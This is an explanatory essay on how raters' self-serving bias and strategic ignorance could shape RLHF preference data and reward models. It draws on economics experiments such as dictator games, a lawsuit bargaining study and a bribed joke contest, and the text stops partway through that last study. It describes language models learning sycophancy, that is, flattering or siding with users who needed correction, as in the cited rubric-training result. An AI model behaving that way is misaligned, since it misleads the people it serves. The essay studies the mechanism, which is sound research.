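# Self-serving bias and moral wiggle room in human feedback data

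## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on people's opinions of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. A rater is anyone whose judgment becomes training data this way, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. People's judgments tend to shift towards conclusions that benefit them, and they often sincerely believe those conclusions. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. A related idea from economics is moral wiggle room, a feature of a situation that lets a person act selfishly without plainly choosing to harm someone. If either one affects ratings, language models may be learning from it.

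Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. She forgot their father's birthday dinner, he complained about her in the family group chat, and she has stopped answering his calls. He asks whether he did anything wrong. In answer A, the chatbot tells him his anger was justified and she owes him an apology. In answer B, it tells him his anger was understandable, but he was partly at fault for shaming her in front of the whole family and should call her. Someone then has to pick the better answer.

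If the man himself picks, he has a stake in the result, because A tells him he was right, and that is pleasant to hear. A stranger has no such reason to favour A. The man's sister has the most to lose from A, but she doesn't rate the answers. He doesn't need to cheat to choose A, because "better" might mean kinder, more practical or truer, and he can settle on whichever meaning suits him without noticing.

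### From a choice to a score

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that had been through RLHF and related training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lambert describes the basic pipeline as three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

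Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran those steps at OpenAI to produce a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the language model to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, six in a ranking of four answers and 36 in a ranking of nine. In the last step, which involved no humans, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

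The reward model gives each answer a single number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a probability. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer that sides with the man and 0.4 to the answer that finds him partly at fault. The difference is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.69, so about 69 in 100 raters should pick the answer that sides with him. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5.

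Training starts from the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. In practice, it minimises the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds 0.37 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.17, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 69 raters in 100 pick A, a score difference of 0.8 fits best, because the natural logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8.

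Suppose that 100 raters with nothing at stake would split evenly over the quarrel. If ten of the fifty who would have picked B had a reason to want A, and that bias led them to switch, the split would become 60 to 40 and the fitted difference would rise from 0 to about 0.41. Because the reward model is trained only on the choices, ten raters who switched out of an honest preference for warmth would have moved the scores by exactly the same amount.

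Reward models seem to reproduce raters' choices faithfully. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the differences between the scores Anthropic's reward models gave to responses with the choices raters had made. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results matched the logistic curve very closely. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices had trained it, so most of what it learned was common to the contractors. This eases concern about one person's quirks, but not about a bias that most raters share.

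The final step does more than predict. For each answer that the language model writes, the training algorithm maximises roughly this quantity:

score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The "old" probability comes from the model that was trained only to imitate the contractors. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The algorithm pushes towards whatever scores higher, and only the penalty limits that push. If raters prefer flattering answers to frank ones by 60–40, nothing in the expression makes the model produce the two kinds in that proportion.

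### Who writes the prompt

Whether a rater has a stake depends a lot on who wrote the prompt. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what each user had wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors might be wrong. A contractor who judged answers about the sibling quarrel would be a third-party rater, someone who gains nothing from either answer and is not the person the answer is about.

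The raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") also played the user. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers, mostly from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, hold conversations with a model. The worker typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and carried on from there. A conversation typically included about four comparisons. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

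The raters wrote the prompts themselves, although *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes them only as choosing as if they had. The data cannot show whether a real problem lay behind a given request. Anthropic sent its regular workers suggestions for things to try, such as having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article, and a person working through such a list cares less about the reply than someone asking for help with a sister who won't answer the phone. At one point, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80 per cent of the data.

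Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects votes from its visitors instead of hiring raters. As *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the one they prefer. Visitors can also keep chatting until they can pick a winner, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) singles out as a strength because nobody can judge a model by its reputation. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million votes.

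The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, but it scores each model rather than each answer. Its votes also serve as a preference dataset, a collection of human choices between answers to the same prompt. The man with the quarrel would most naturally turn up here, because he wants an answer. He tells the story his own way and then judges the response.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, includes both prompts that raters wrote and prompts they were given. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and gathered 233,319 comparisons. In each comparison, the rater picked one of four replies written by a model, which the researchers had prompted to make the replies express different values. Some conversations opened with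 one of 1,146 prepared prompts, which the same model had drafted and professional translators had translated into the other languages. In the others, the rater wrote the first prompt, and the instructions encouraged raters to bring up something important to them, such as work, religion, family or relationships. Raters wrote every prompt after the first in both kinds of conversation.

A rater who faces a prepared prompt is close to a third party, but half an hour later the same rater may be asking about their own marriage. The prepared prompts also avoid some sensitive topics, because Zhang and colleagues told the drafting model to produce nothing about mental or emotional health, or about politics. The dataset is useful because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. In HH-RLHF, each prompt had a single rater, so nobody can compare the prompt author's choice with a stranger's.

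### Ratings by people and ratings by models

The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. Human preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Family quarrels fall under human preferences because no program can verify who should apologize.

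Language models now do much of the rating too. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls model judges an established way of evaluating answers and agreement with human judgments a central requirement for trusting them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains two judges directly on human choices and the rater's explanation of each choice, a sentence or two long. A bias in human ratings can therefore reach a chatbot through a judge that learned to agree with people. Largely for this reason, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target instead of the truth.

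Model judges can also introduce a bias that did not come from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model against rubrics (written grading criteria) that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It was about three percentage points more likely to endorse claims it should have challenged than the same model trained against rubrics that played those values down. They chose these values because they expected them to cause problems, so the result is evidence that the mechanism exists but little evidence of how common it is. Still, a chatbot that flatters its users is not, on its own, evidence that human raters were self-serving.

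### The argument in six premises

The case that self-serving bias enters language models through human ratings has six premises.

1. Some raters have a stake in which answer wins.
2. The instructions leave raters enough freedom to pick either answer in good conscience.
3. People who have a stake and an excuse bend their judgments towards what benefits them.
4. Knowing that the judgment will train an AI does not remove this tendency.
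5. The tendency leaves traces in preference datasets, where raters favour answers that take the user's side more often than the merits warrant.
6. The bias survives when a reward model pools the choices of many raters.

If all six hold, RLHF will teach models some sycophancy, which means agreeing with or approving of users who needed correction or challenge.

The premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the first two, at least in part, by reading how a company collected its data and what it told its raters. The third comes from experiments in economics and psychology, where participants usually divided money and knew nothing about reward models. No known experiment has given a random half of real preference raters a stake in the outcome. Applying the third premise to RLHF is therefore an argument from analogy. The fourth premise is one place where the analogy could fail,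 because people might be more or less careful when a machine will copy them.

The fifth premise is hard to test because the man may have been right. A preference for answers that take the user's side doesn't establish bias until someone checks whether the user deserved that support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in all three datasets and found a weak and uneven lean toward the user's side.

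Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that standard practice assumes pooling ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The assumption is reasonable for careless errors, since a rater who misreads a prompt is about as likely to favour one answer as the other. But their analysis of two datasets suggests that errors do not always cancel out. When they dropped the raters whose answers were least consistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their concern is with raters who have no settled opinion, not raters with something to gain, so this is evidence against automatic cancellation but not evidence of self-serving bias.

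Self-serving errors tend not to cancel out, because they push the training data in the same direction. Suppose the sister also goes to Chatbot Arena, types in her version of events, and votes for the answer that blames her brother. Her vote and his disagree about the quarrel, but both give the higher score to the answer that sided with the person typing.

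## Moral wiggle room and strategic ignorance

Much of the evidence that people exploit excuses comes from a game in which one person divides a few dollars with a stranger. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), the paper that coined the term, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang introduced versions of the game that give this person an excuse to be selfish. Many people had shared the money in earlier experiments with the game. The three researchers suspected that some of them didn't care much about the stranger and mainly disliked looking unfair, to others or to themselves.

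### Four versions of one game

Economists call this a dictator game because one player (the dictator) decides and the other (the receiver) has to accept the result. The dictator plays once and never learns who the receiver is. Option A pays the dictator $6 and the receiver $1. Option B pays each of them $5, so choosing B costs the dictator $1 and gives the receiver $4 more. In this open version, 74 per cent of dictators chose B, as Spiekermann reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013).

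In the hidden-payoff version, the dictator still gets $6 for A and $5 for B, but doesn't know what the receiver gets. Two sets of payoffs are equally likely:

| | If their interests conflict | If their interests align |
|---|---|---|
| A | dictator $6, receiver $1 | dictator $6, receiver $5 |
| B | dictator $5, receiver $5 | dictator $5, receiver $1 |

One click on a button shows which column applies. The click is free, and the dictator can also choose without it.

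Dictators who would pick B in the open game have a good reason to click the button, since it shows whether giving up the dollar will help. If they all clicked, no more than about 26 per cent of dictators, the share who were selfish in the open game, would skip it. But 44 per cent skipped it, and 86 per cent of those chose A. When interests conflicted, only 37 per cent of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the open game.

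A dictator who hasn't looked at the receiver's payoffs can defend taking A. The receiver gets $3 on average from either option, so choosing B without looking gives up a dollar and doesn't help the receiver on average. Any selfish step comes earlier, when the dictator decides not to click. This is strategic ignorance, which means avoiding free or cheap information about harm to others to keep an excuse. Many researchers call it willful ignorance.

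Another version has two dictators and one receiver, and the selfish outcome happens only if both dictators choose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the paper, explains the idea with ice cream. Bob and Alice would both like chocolate, which people consider sinful, but they order vanilla to avoid disapproval. If they get chocolate only when both ask for it, nobody can single either of them out, and they may both ask. The dictators in this version chose selfishly more often than dictators in the open game. A simple wish for a fair result doesn't easily explain this, because either dictator could guarantee one by choosing B.

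Pivotality, the degree to which one person's choice decides the outcome, changes for someone who chooses A. A dictator can choose A and tell herself that the other dictator will decide the outcome.

In the last version, a timer could run out before the dictator chose, and then the computer decided. The receiver saw the result but couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had produced it. Dictators were less generous in this version too.

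### Three excuses

The hidden-payoff, two-dictator and timer versions give a selfish person three different excuses: not knowing how the choice affects the other person, not deciding the outcome alone, and not being identifiable as the one who chose. Someone who votes on chatbot answers can often use all three at once. The man who quarrelled with his sister has told the chatbot only his side of the story. His vote is one among millions, and his sister will never see it. None of the experiments here tested whether several excuses together have a larger effect than one.

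Spiekermann sorts excuses differently, by what a person keeps unclear and from whom. People can obscure what an action does or which moral rule applies, and they can obscure it from themselves or from someone else. Dictators who don't click keep themselves from learning what their action does. The timer lets them keep the receiver from knowing who acted.

Spiekermann's own example of misleading others is an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner with 701 members of the public, run through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Dictators divided either €1,000 or €3,000. Some dictators with the larger sum took advantage of receivers' ignorance to appear fair, but few did. When receivers would not learn which sum it was, 7.6 per cent of dictators with €3,000 gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum, compared with 2.6 per cent when receivers would find out.

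A rater who picks whichever meaning of "better" suits him obscures the rule he is applying but not the facts. Experiments on biased judgments of fairness and quality are therefore more relevant to this behavior than the clicking game is.

Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that not all of these count as moral wiggle room. They would reserve the term for situations that make a person's intentions hard to read. The two-dictator version does not do this when the result is selfish, because the receiver then knows that both dictators chose it. They attribute the selfishness in that version to diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less responsible because others share the decision. The distinction matters for AI training because a rater's small share in the result and a rater's ignorance of the facts would call for different remedies.

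### A stricter replication

Skipping a button is a slightly ambiguous act, since people may have found the click a nuisance or wanted their money sooner. People also tend to judge harm they cause by inaction more leniently than harm they cause by action, so skipping the button may have felt innocent when actively choosing ignorance would not have.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, replaced the computer with paper folders. Dictators who didn't know the receiver's payoffs had to open one of two folders, one labelled as revealing those payoffs and the other as not. Opening either took the same effort and time. Each dictator then chose an envelope of cash, took out their own share and dropped the rest in a box for the receiver. The procedure was double-blind, so neither the experimenters nor the receivers could tell who had chosen what.

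The results were similar to the original ones. In the open game, 78 per cent chose fairly, compared with 22 per cent when the payoffs were hidden and interests were in conflict. Fifty-three per cent of the dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them chose A.

The study had only 54 students, half of them dictators, so each percentage is based on only a few people. One result also doesn't fit the excuse explanation well. Of the dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60 per cent still took the extra dollar, compared with 25 per cent in the original study, though the difference was not statistically significant. Larson and Capra suggest that even these dictators had some deniability, because the receivers couldn't know whether they had looked.

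They also asked the receivers why a dictator might choose ignorance. One wrote that "it is better to remain in denial" about the consequences. Such answers are evidence of how the choice looks to other people, who may be wrong about the motive.

### The pooled evidence

In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, covering 56 treatment effects from variations on the hidden-payoff game. About 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. People chose the altruistic option 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

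The fall of 15.6 points is much smaller than the 37 points in the original experiment or the 56 in Larson and Capra's, so those early figures are a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. The average rate of ignorance has replicated better. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found a median of 44 per cent across 14 studies that used the original game, the same as in the original experiment, though individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent.

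These averages don't show why people avoid the information. Some people may skip the button because they would share if they knew, and not knowing gives them an excuse to take the money. At least two other kinds of people might skip it without looking for an excuse: those who would take the money whatever they learned, and those who weren't paying attention.

The original results can't separate these explanations. Of the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 75 per cent chose fairly, almost the same as the 74 per cent in the open game. We would expect this if the people who skipped the button were a random sample who had overlooked it. If the less generous people had skipped it, those who clicked should have been fairer than average.

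The much larger pooled sample does show this difference. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who conducted the meta-analysis, reports that people who chose to learn the consequences made the altruistic choice seven percentage points more often than people who were simply told. People who care about the other person are therefore more likely to choose to learn the consequences.

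This supports the excuse explanation but doesn't prove it. Suppose some people skip the button because they don't care, and others skip it because they aren't paying attention. Those who click would be more generous than average because the uncaring people would not be among them. Overall generosity would also fall, because some inattentive people would have shared if told. Both pooled results would then appear without anyone looking for an excuse. The researchers describe their evidence as consistent with excuse-seeking, but Scientific American reports that they can't rule out that some people failed to click for other reasons.

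### How ignorance could protect a good opinion of oneself

The excuse explanation leaves unclear why not looking would help a woman think well of herself if she knows that she chose not to look. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this with a signalling model, in which actions reveal what sort of person someone is. The audience in such models is usually other people, but here it is the woman herself, on the assumption that people can't see their own motives clearly and partly infer them from what they did.

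In the model, each person has some degree of altruism, θ, between 0 and 1. A good deed costs c. With probability p it is worth w to someone else, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Before deciding, a person can find out which is true at a cost k, which is zero when the information is free. She tries to maximise

a × (θW − c) − k × I + µ × (estimate of her own θ)

Here a is 1 if she does the good deed and 0 if she doesn't, W is what the deed is really worth (w or 0), and I is 1 if she looks. The last term is self-image, and µ is how much she cares about it. She estimates her own altruism as the average among people who act as she did.

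If she looks, learns that the deed would help and refuses, her self-image falls to its lowest level, because only a wholly selfish person would do that. If she looks and does the deed, she sees herself as generous but gives up c. If she doesn't look, she joins everyone else who didn't look, some of whom care a little about others, so her self-image suffers less than if she had refused knowingly.

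Grossman and van der Weele prove that there can be an equilibrium in which people above a certain level of altruism find out whether a good deed would help, and do it if it would, while people below that level choose not to find out and keep their money.

Suppose the deed costs 1, is worth 2 if it helps, and has a 90 per cent chance of helping. Looking is free, µ is 0.6, and people's altruism is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cut-off is then one third. Average altruism is one sixth among people who don't look and two thirds among people who do.

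Suppose a woman is just below the cut-off, at 0.32. If she doesn't look, she keeps her money and gets 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.10 from her self-image. If she looks and the deed would help, doing it is worth 0.32 × 2 − 1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.04 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she does it. If she looks and the deed wouldn't help, she keeps her money and her good self-image, which is worth 0.40. Looking is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.076 on average. This is less than 0.10, so she prefers not to look, although she would have done the right thing if she had looked.

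This explains why people in the original experiment who share when they know the facts will pass up a free chance to learn them. The woman can tell herself truthfully that she would have helped if she had known. Others below the cut-off would have refused even if they had known, but they are hard to tell apart from her because they didn't look either.

The model shows that ignorance can work as an excuse, but not that it does in practice. The proof assumes that the deed is likely enough to help, and the threshold depends on the model's other quantities. The same equations also allow a pattern in which not looking is so stigmatized that people who care about their image always look. Only experiments can show which pattern people follow.

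Grossman and van der Weele ran two experiments. In the first, some dictators could reveal the receiver's payoffs before choosing between A and B, as in the original experiment. Others first had to state what they would choose under each possible set of payoffs, and could reveal the actual payoffs only afterwards. A person who just wants to make a good decision should look more often beforehand, when the information can still affect the choice. But 54 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they could look before choosing, compared with 26 per cent when they could look only afterwards. Once they had committed to their choices, ignorance no longer gave them an excuse, and most of them looked. But stating a choice for each case also makes people think about both sets of payoffs, and this closer attention may explain some of the increase in looking.

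In the second experiment, the 33 dictators in one group had to pay €0.50 to stay ignorant, and about four of them (12 per cent) did. Inattention is a poor explanation for their choice, because they had to pay for it. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28 per cent.

### How much is just inattention

Exley and Kessler (2023) tested the excuse explanation in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* by removing the need for an excuse. Some participants played the usual game. Others saw the same options and the same button, but the dictator's share went to another stranger, so these participants had no selfish choice to excuse. If they wanted to feel fair, they could click the button and then choose fairly at no cost to themselves.

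In the first of six studies, 67 per cent of people avoided the information in the usual game, and about 54 per cent still avoided it when their own pay was not at stake. Exley and Kessler attribute the 13-point difference, about 19 per cent of all the avoidance, to image concerns. Across the six studies, which involved 6,421 people, the share attributed to image concerns ranged from 14 to 34 per cent.

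Much earlier work estimated the role of image from the difference between the share of people who avoid information and the share who act selfishly when they know the facts. That method would attribute between 40 and 56 per cent of the avoidance to image, but it wrongly counts generous people who didn't understand what the button was for as people looking for an excuse.

People might pay less attention when their own money isn't involved, so Exley and Kessler ran a version in which each participant received both payments. Clicking the button now showed people how to earn more for themselves, but 55 per cent still didn't click. Always choosing A would have earned them 90 cents on average, whereas clicking and then choosing the better option would have earned $1.05. It is hard to explain this avoidance as a search for an excuse.

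The layout of the choice affected how often people avoided information more than the motive did. In the usual design, people can pick A, pick B or reveal the payoffs, all at the same stage. When Exley and Kessler made them first answer whether they wanted to see the payoffs, the share who avoided the information fell from 65 to 21 per cent. It also fell from 45 to 20 per cent in a version where all the money went to strangers and nobody's interests conflicted, so participants had nothing to excuse. Ignorance may be a worse excuse when a person has to choose it explicitly, but that would not explain the second drop.

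Most of this work was done online for payments of around 50 cents, conditions in which inattention is likely to be common. The two studies that paid dollars, one with students in a laboratory and one online, gave the highest estimates for image, at 34 and 29 per cent. The difference may be chance, and Exley and Kessler warn against reading much into the exact percentages. Still, these two studies are the closest to the original in what people stood to gain.

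Larson and Capra's result is still hard to explain by inattention, since about half of their participants opened a folder marked as keeping them ignorant. Other findings don't clearly support any one explanation. Grossman and Hua report that putting the reveal decision and the money decision on separate screens sharply reduced ignorance in one experiment and made almost no difference in another. They also list studies that found no effect, including one with Norwegian participants, and pilot studies in which small wording changes had large effects.

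Both sides are probably right about some people. The experiments in which people looked afterwards, or paid not to look, are hard to explain without self-image. But in the most direct test, most of the people who avoided information seem to have had more ordinary reasons. The evidence for the behaviour itself is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. People tend to choose less fairly when they would have to take an extra step to see the harm to someone else. This happened in all five of Exley and Kessler's studies that made the comparison, although in one of them the increase was only seven points and could have been chance.

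### What this means for raters

Raters can also choose whether to seek information that might change their vote. The man with the quarrel could ask the chatbot how his sister would tell the story, or read the less welcome answer to the end before voting. A contractor could check a factual claim in an answer that sounds right. These checks take more effort than clicking the button, so people presumably skip them more often.

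If self-image is the main cause, the man should avoid his sister's side of the story more than a third-party rater would, because only he might have to apologise. In Grossman and van der Weele's model, people are most drawn to ignorance when the truth is likely to demand something of them, so the more he suspects that she has a point, the more reason he has to avoid hearing it.

If inattention is the main cause, the stranger will skip the same checks, so replacing the man with a contractor would do little to get the checks done. In that case, a rating screen that showed people the missing information would help a lot.

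Inattention can still bias feedback in one direction. In the dictator game, the dictator's payoff was always on the screen and the receiver's was behind the button, so people who didn't bother to look mostly chose what was good for the dictator. A prompt about a family quarrel is similar because it gives the man's account but not his sister's. A contractor who reads it quickly and takes it at face value may also prefer the answer that tells the man he was right, even if the contractor has nothing to gain.

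Careless raters and self-serving ones could therefore produce the same bias in a preference dataset. Grossman and van der Weele's first experiment suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could offer some users the other person's side of the story before they vote, and the rest only afterwards. Inattentive users should open it about equally often in both groups, or more often beforehand, when it can still help them choose. Users protecting their self-image should be more willing to open it after they have voted.

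## Self-serving judgments of fairness and quality

A dictator who never clicks the button gets an extra dollar without having to form an opinion about the receiver, but a rater has to form an opinion about the answers. The man who quarrelled with his sister might see that answer B is better and still vote for answer A, which takes his side, because he likes it. Or he might read both and become convinced that A is better.

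The vote looks the same in the data whether the rater knows that B is better or believes that A is, but the two cases call for different remedies. A warning that someone will check his votes might stop him if he knows that B is better. If he believes in A, the warning does nothing, because he expects the checker to agree with him. When a rater who believes in A is asked to explain his choice, he will write a sincere but wrong explanation, which a model judge may learn from.

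### Picking the rule that pays

The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people how much someone should be paid for ten hours of work if another person received $25 for seven hours of the same work. They asked some people to imagine that they had worked the seven hours and others that they had worked the ten. The ten hours would earn $25 if both workers got the same total, and about $35.71 if they got the same hourly rate. On average, people thought $35.24 was fair for the ten hours if they had worked them, and $30.29 if somebody else had. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) cite these answers as evidence of self-serving bias.

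The higher figure is almost exactly equal hourly pay. The lower one is about halfway between that and paying everyone the same total, as if half of the people had chosen each rule. People can arrive at the lower figure without adopting an unusual principle, since many would defend either rule with nothing at stake.

Messick and Sentis later suggested that people try out several notions of fairness, work out what each would give them, and keep the one with the result they like best. Their choice is then sure to be fair in some sense. Rabin (1995) quotes the passage in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*. Messick and Sentis suspected that people quickly know what they want, at least in simple decisions, and that most of the mental work goes into "generating arguments and principles to support the preference". The man who settles on the meaning of "better" that favours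 answer A is doing the same thing when he judges quality.

### A rule with a loophole

The economist Matthew Rabin built a formal model around this idea. The model depends on the difference between caring about other people and obeying a rule about them. His example is a shopper who enjoys grapes but suspects that the growers exploit farm workers. Eating the grapes gives her pleasure v, between 0 and 1, and with probability q it also does harm of size 1.

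A shopper who cares about the workers counts the harm as a cost of her own:

value of eating = v − q

She eats the grapes if q is no higher than v. A shopper who follows a rule wants only the grapes, but she won't eat them if the risk of harm is above some limit y:

value of eating = v if q ≤ y, and v − 1 if q > y

Both shoppers value not eating at 0. If y equals v, they make the same choices whenever they hold the same belief about the risk, so nobody could tell them apart by what they buy.

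The two shoppers differ once they can learn more. Let v and y both be 0.4, and let the risk be 0.3, so both eat the grapes. Suppose someone offers each shopper a free and perfectly accurate report on the farm. Without it, the caring shopper gets 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. With it, she eats only when the grapes are harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so she reads it. The rule-follower would also get 0.28 with the report, but she gets the full 0.4 without it because she already has permission to eat and could lose it by reading the report, so she declines it.

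If the risk is 0.5 instead, the rule forbids the grapes and the rule-follower becomes curious, but she may prefer a vague report to an accurate one. An accurate report would clear the grapes half the time. Suppose she can choose a vaguer one that warns her only one time in six, always correctly, and otherwise mildly reassures her. Once reassured, she should put the risk at 0.4, which her rule just allows. She then gets to eat the grapes five times in six, and they do harm in two-fifths of those cases.

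Rabin's rule-follower draws correct conclusions from whatever she reads. Her bias comes only from what she chooses to read and when she stops. The model therefore fits strategic ignorance better than it fits a person who misinterprets the evidence she reads, although Rabin notes that much of the uncertainty could be about which moral standard applies instead of about the facts. The model also assumes that she does not hold herself responsible for how she gathers evidence. If she did, as negligence law does with companies that avoid learning about their products, she would behave much like the caring shopper.

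Rabin makes the easily tested prediction that people will behave better if they think a moral question through before they know where their own interest lies, because they can't always undo a disinterested judgment once they have made it. The order would make no difference to a person who simply weighs her own pleasure against other people's losses.

### The same lawsuit from two sides

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published a test of this kind in 1995, using a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair of participants, one played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Everybody read the same case file, predicted what a real judge had awarded, and said privately what settlement would be fair. Each pair then bargained for real money. Delay cost both sides money, and if they couldn't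 agree, the defendant paid what the judge had awarded.

Some people learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the case file, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned their role before reading, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,500 higher than defendants did. The gap was about $6,900 among those who learned it afterwards. Bargaining failed in 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles while reading, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

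Greed alone does not easily explain this, because a plaintiff wants a large settlement just as much whether she learns her role before or after reading the case. The predictions were private, so they couldn't intimidate the other side, and people earned a bonus for getting close to the judge's figure. A plaintiff who exaggerated on purpose would have been giving up money. The simplest explanation is that knowing their side changed how people interpreted the case as they read it.

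Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review these experiments and likewise argue that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and causes negotiations to fail. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports an earlier experiment with a different task, in which people negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Negotiators' views of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side.

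Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides in such talks appeal to what comparable districts pay, but deciding which districts are comparable takes judgment. The study found self-serving judgments there too. It is weaker evidence than the lawsuit experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign people to sides, and negotiators may have given answers meant to help their side in the talks.

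Self-serving reasoning is easier when the facts are vague. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) cites studies by James Konow (2000) and by Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) as evidence that people act more selfishly when they can exploit ambiguity or subjectivity. In Haisley and Weber's experiment, the selfish option left the receiver's payment to a lottery, and dictators chose it more often when they didn't know the lottery's odds. Unknown odds are no better for the receiver, but they let the dictator assume the receiver has a good chance of being paid.

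### Two jokes and two bribes

Nobody can say for certain what a fair settlement was in a fairness experiment, but when people judge quality, researchers can at least ask a crowd of strangers who have nothing to gain. *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) did this in the laboratory experiment closest to a pairwise rating of chatbot answers.

Two students each had ten minutes to write a joke about economists. Each had $10 in one-dollar bills, and the writer of the winning joke would receive a $10 prize. The writers then learned that they could put up to $5 in the envelope with their joke. A third student, the referee, sat in a separate room with $5 of her own. She opened both envelopes, rated each joke from 0 to 10, and put a winner card in one envelope and a loser card in the other. The three then repeated the exercise with jokes about psychologists, without the writers learning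 who had won the first round.

The referee kept only the winner's bribe in one version, returning the loser's, and kept both in another, whoever won. Gneezy and colleagues measured quality by the verdicts of 752 other students, third-party raters who later judged the jokes without knowing about any bribes. About 22 of them judged each pair. One joke counted as better only if at least 65 per cent of these raters preferred it, which happened in 63 per cent of the pairs.

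| | Referee keeps the winner's bribe | Referee keeps both bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bribe won | 86% | 64% |
| Better joke won | 57% | 90% |
| Better joke won, bribes unequal | 45% | 100% |
| Better joke won, bribes equal | 80% | 78% |

Referees who could keep only the winner's bribe picked the better joke only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The bottom row shows that they could tell the jokes apart. Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the research gives 84 per cent instead of 90 for referees who kept both bribes, but the conclusion is the same.

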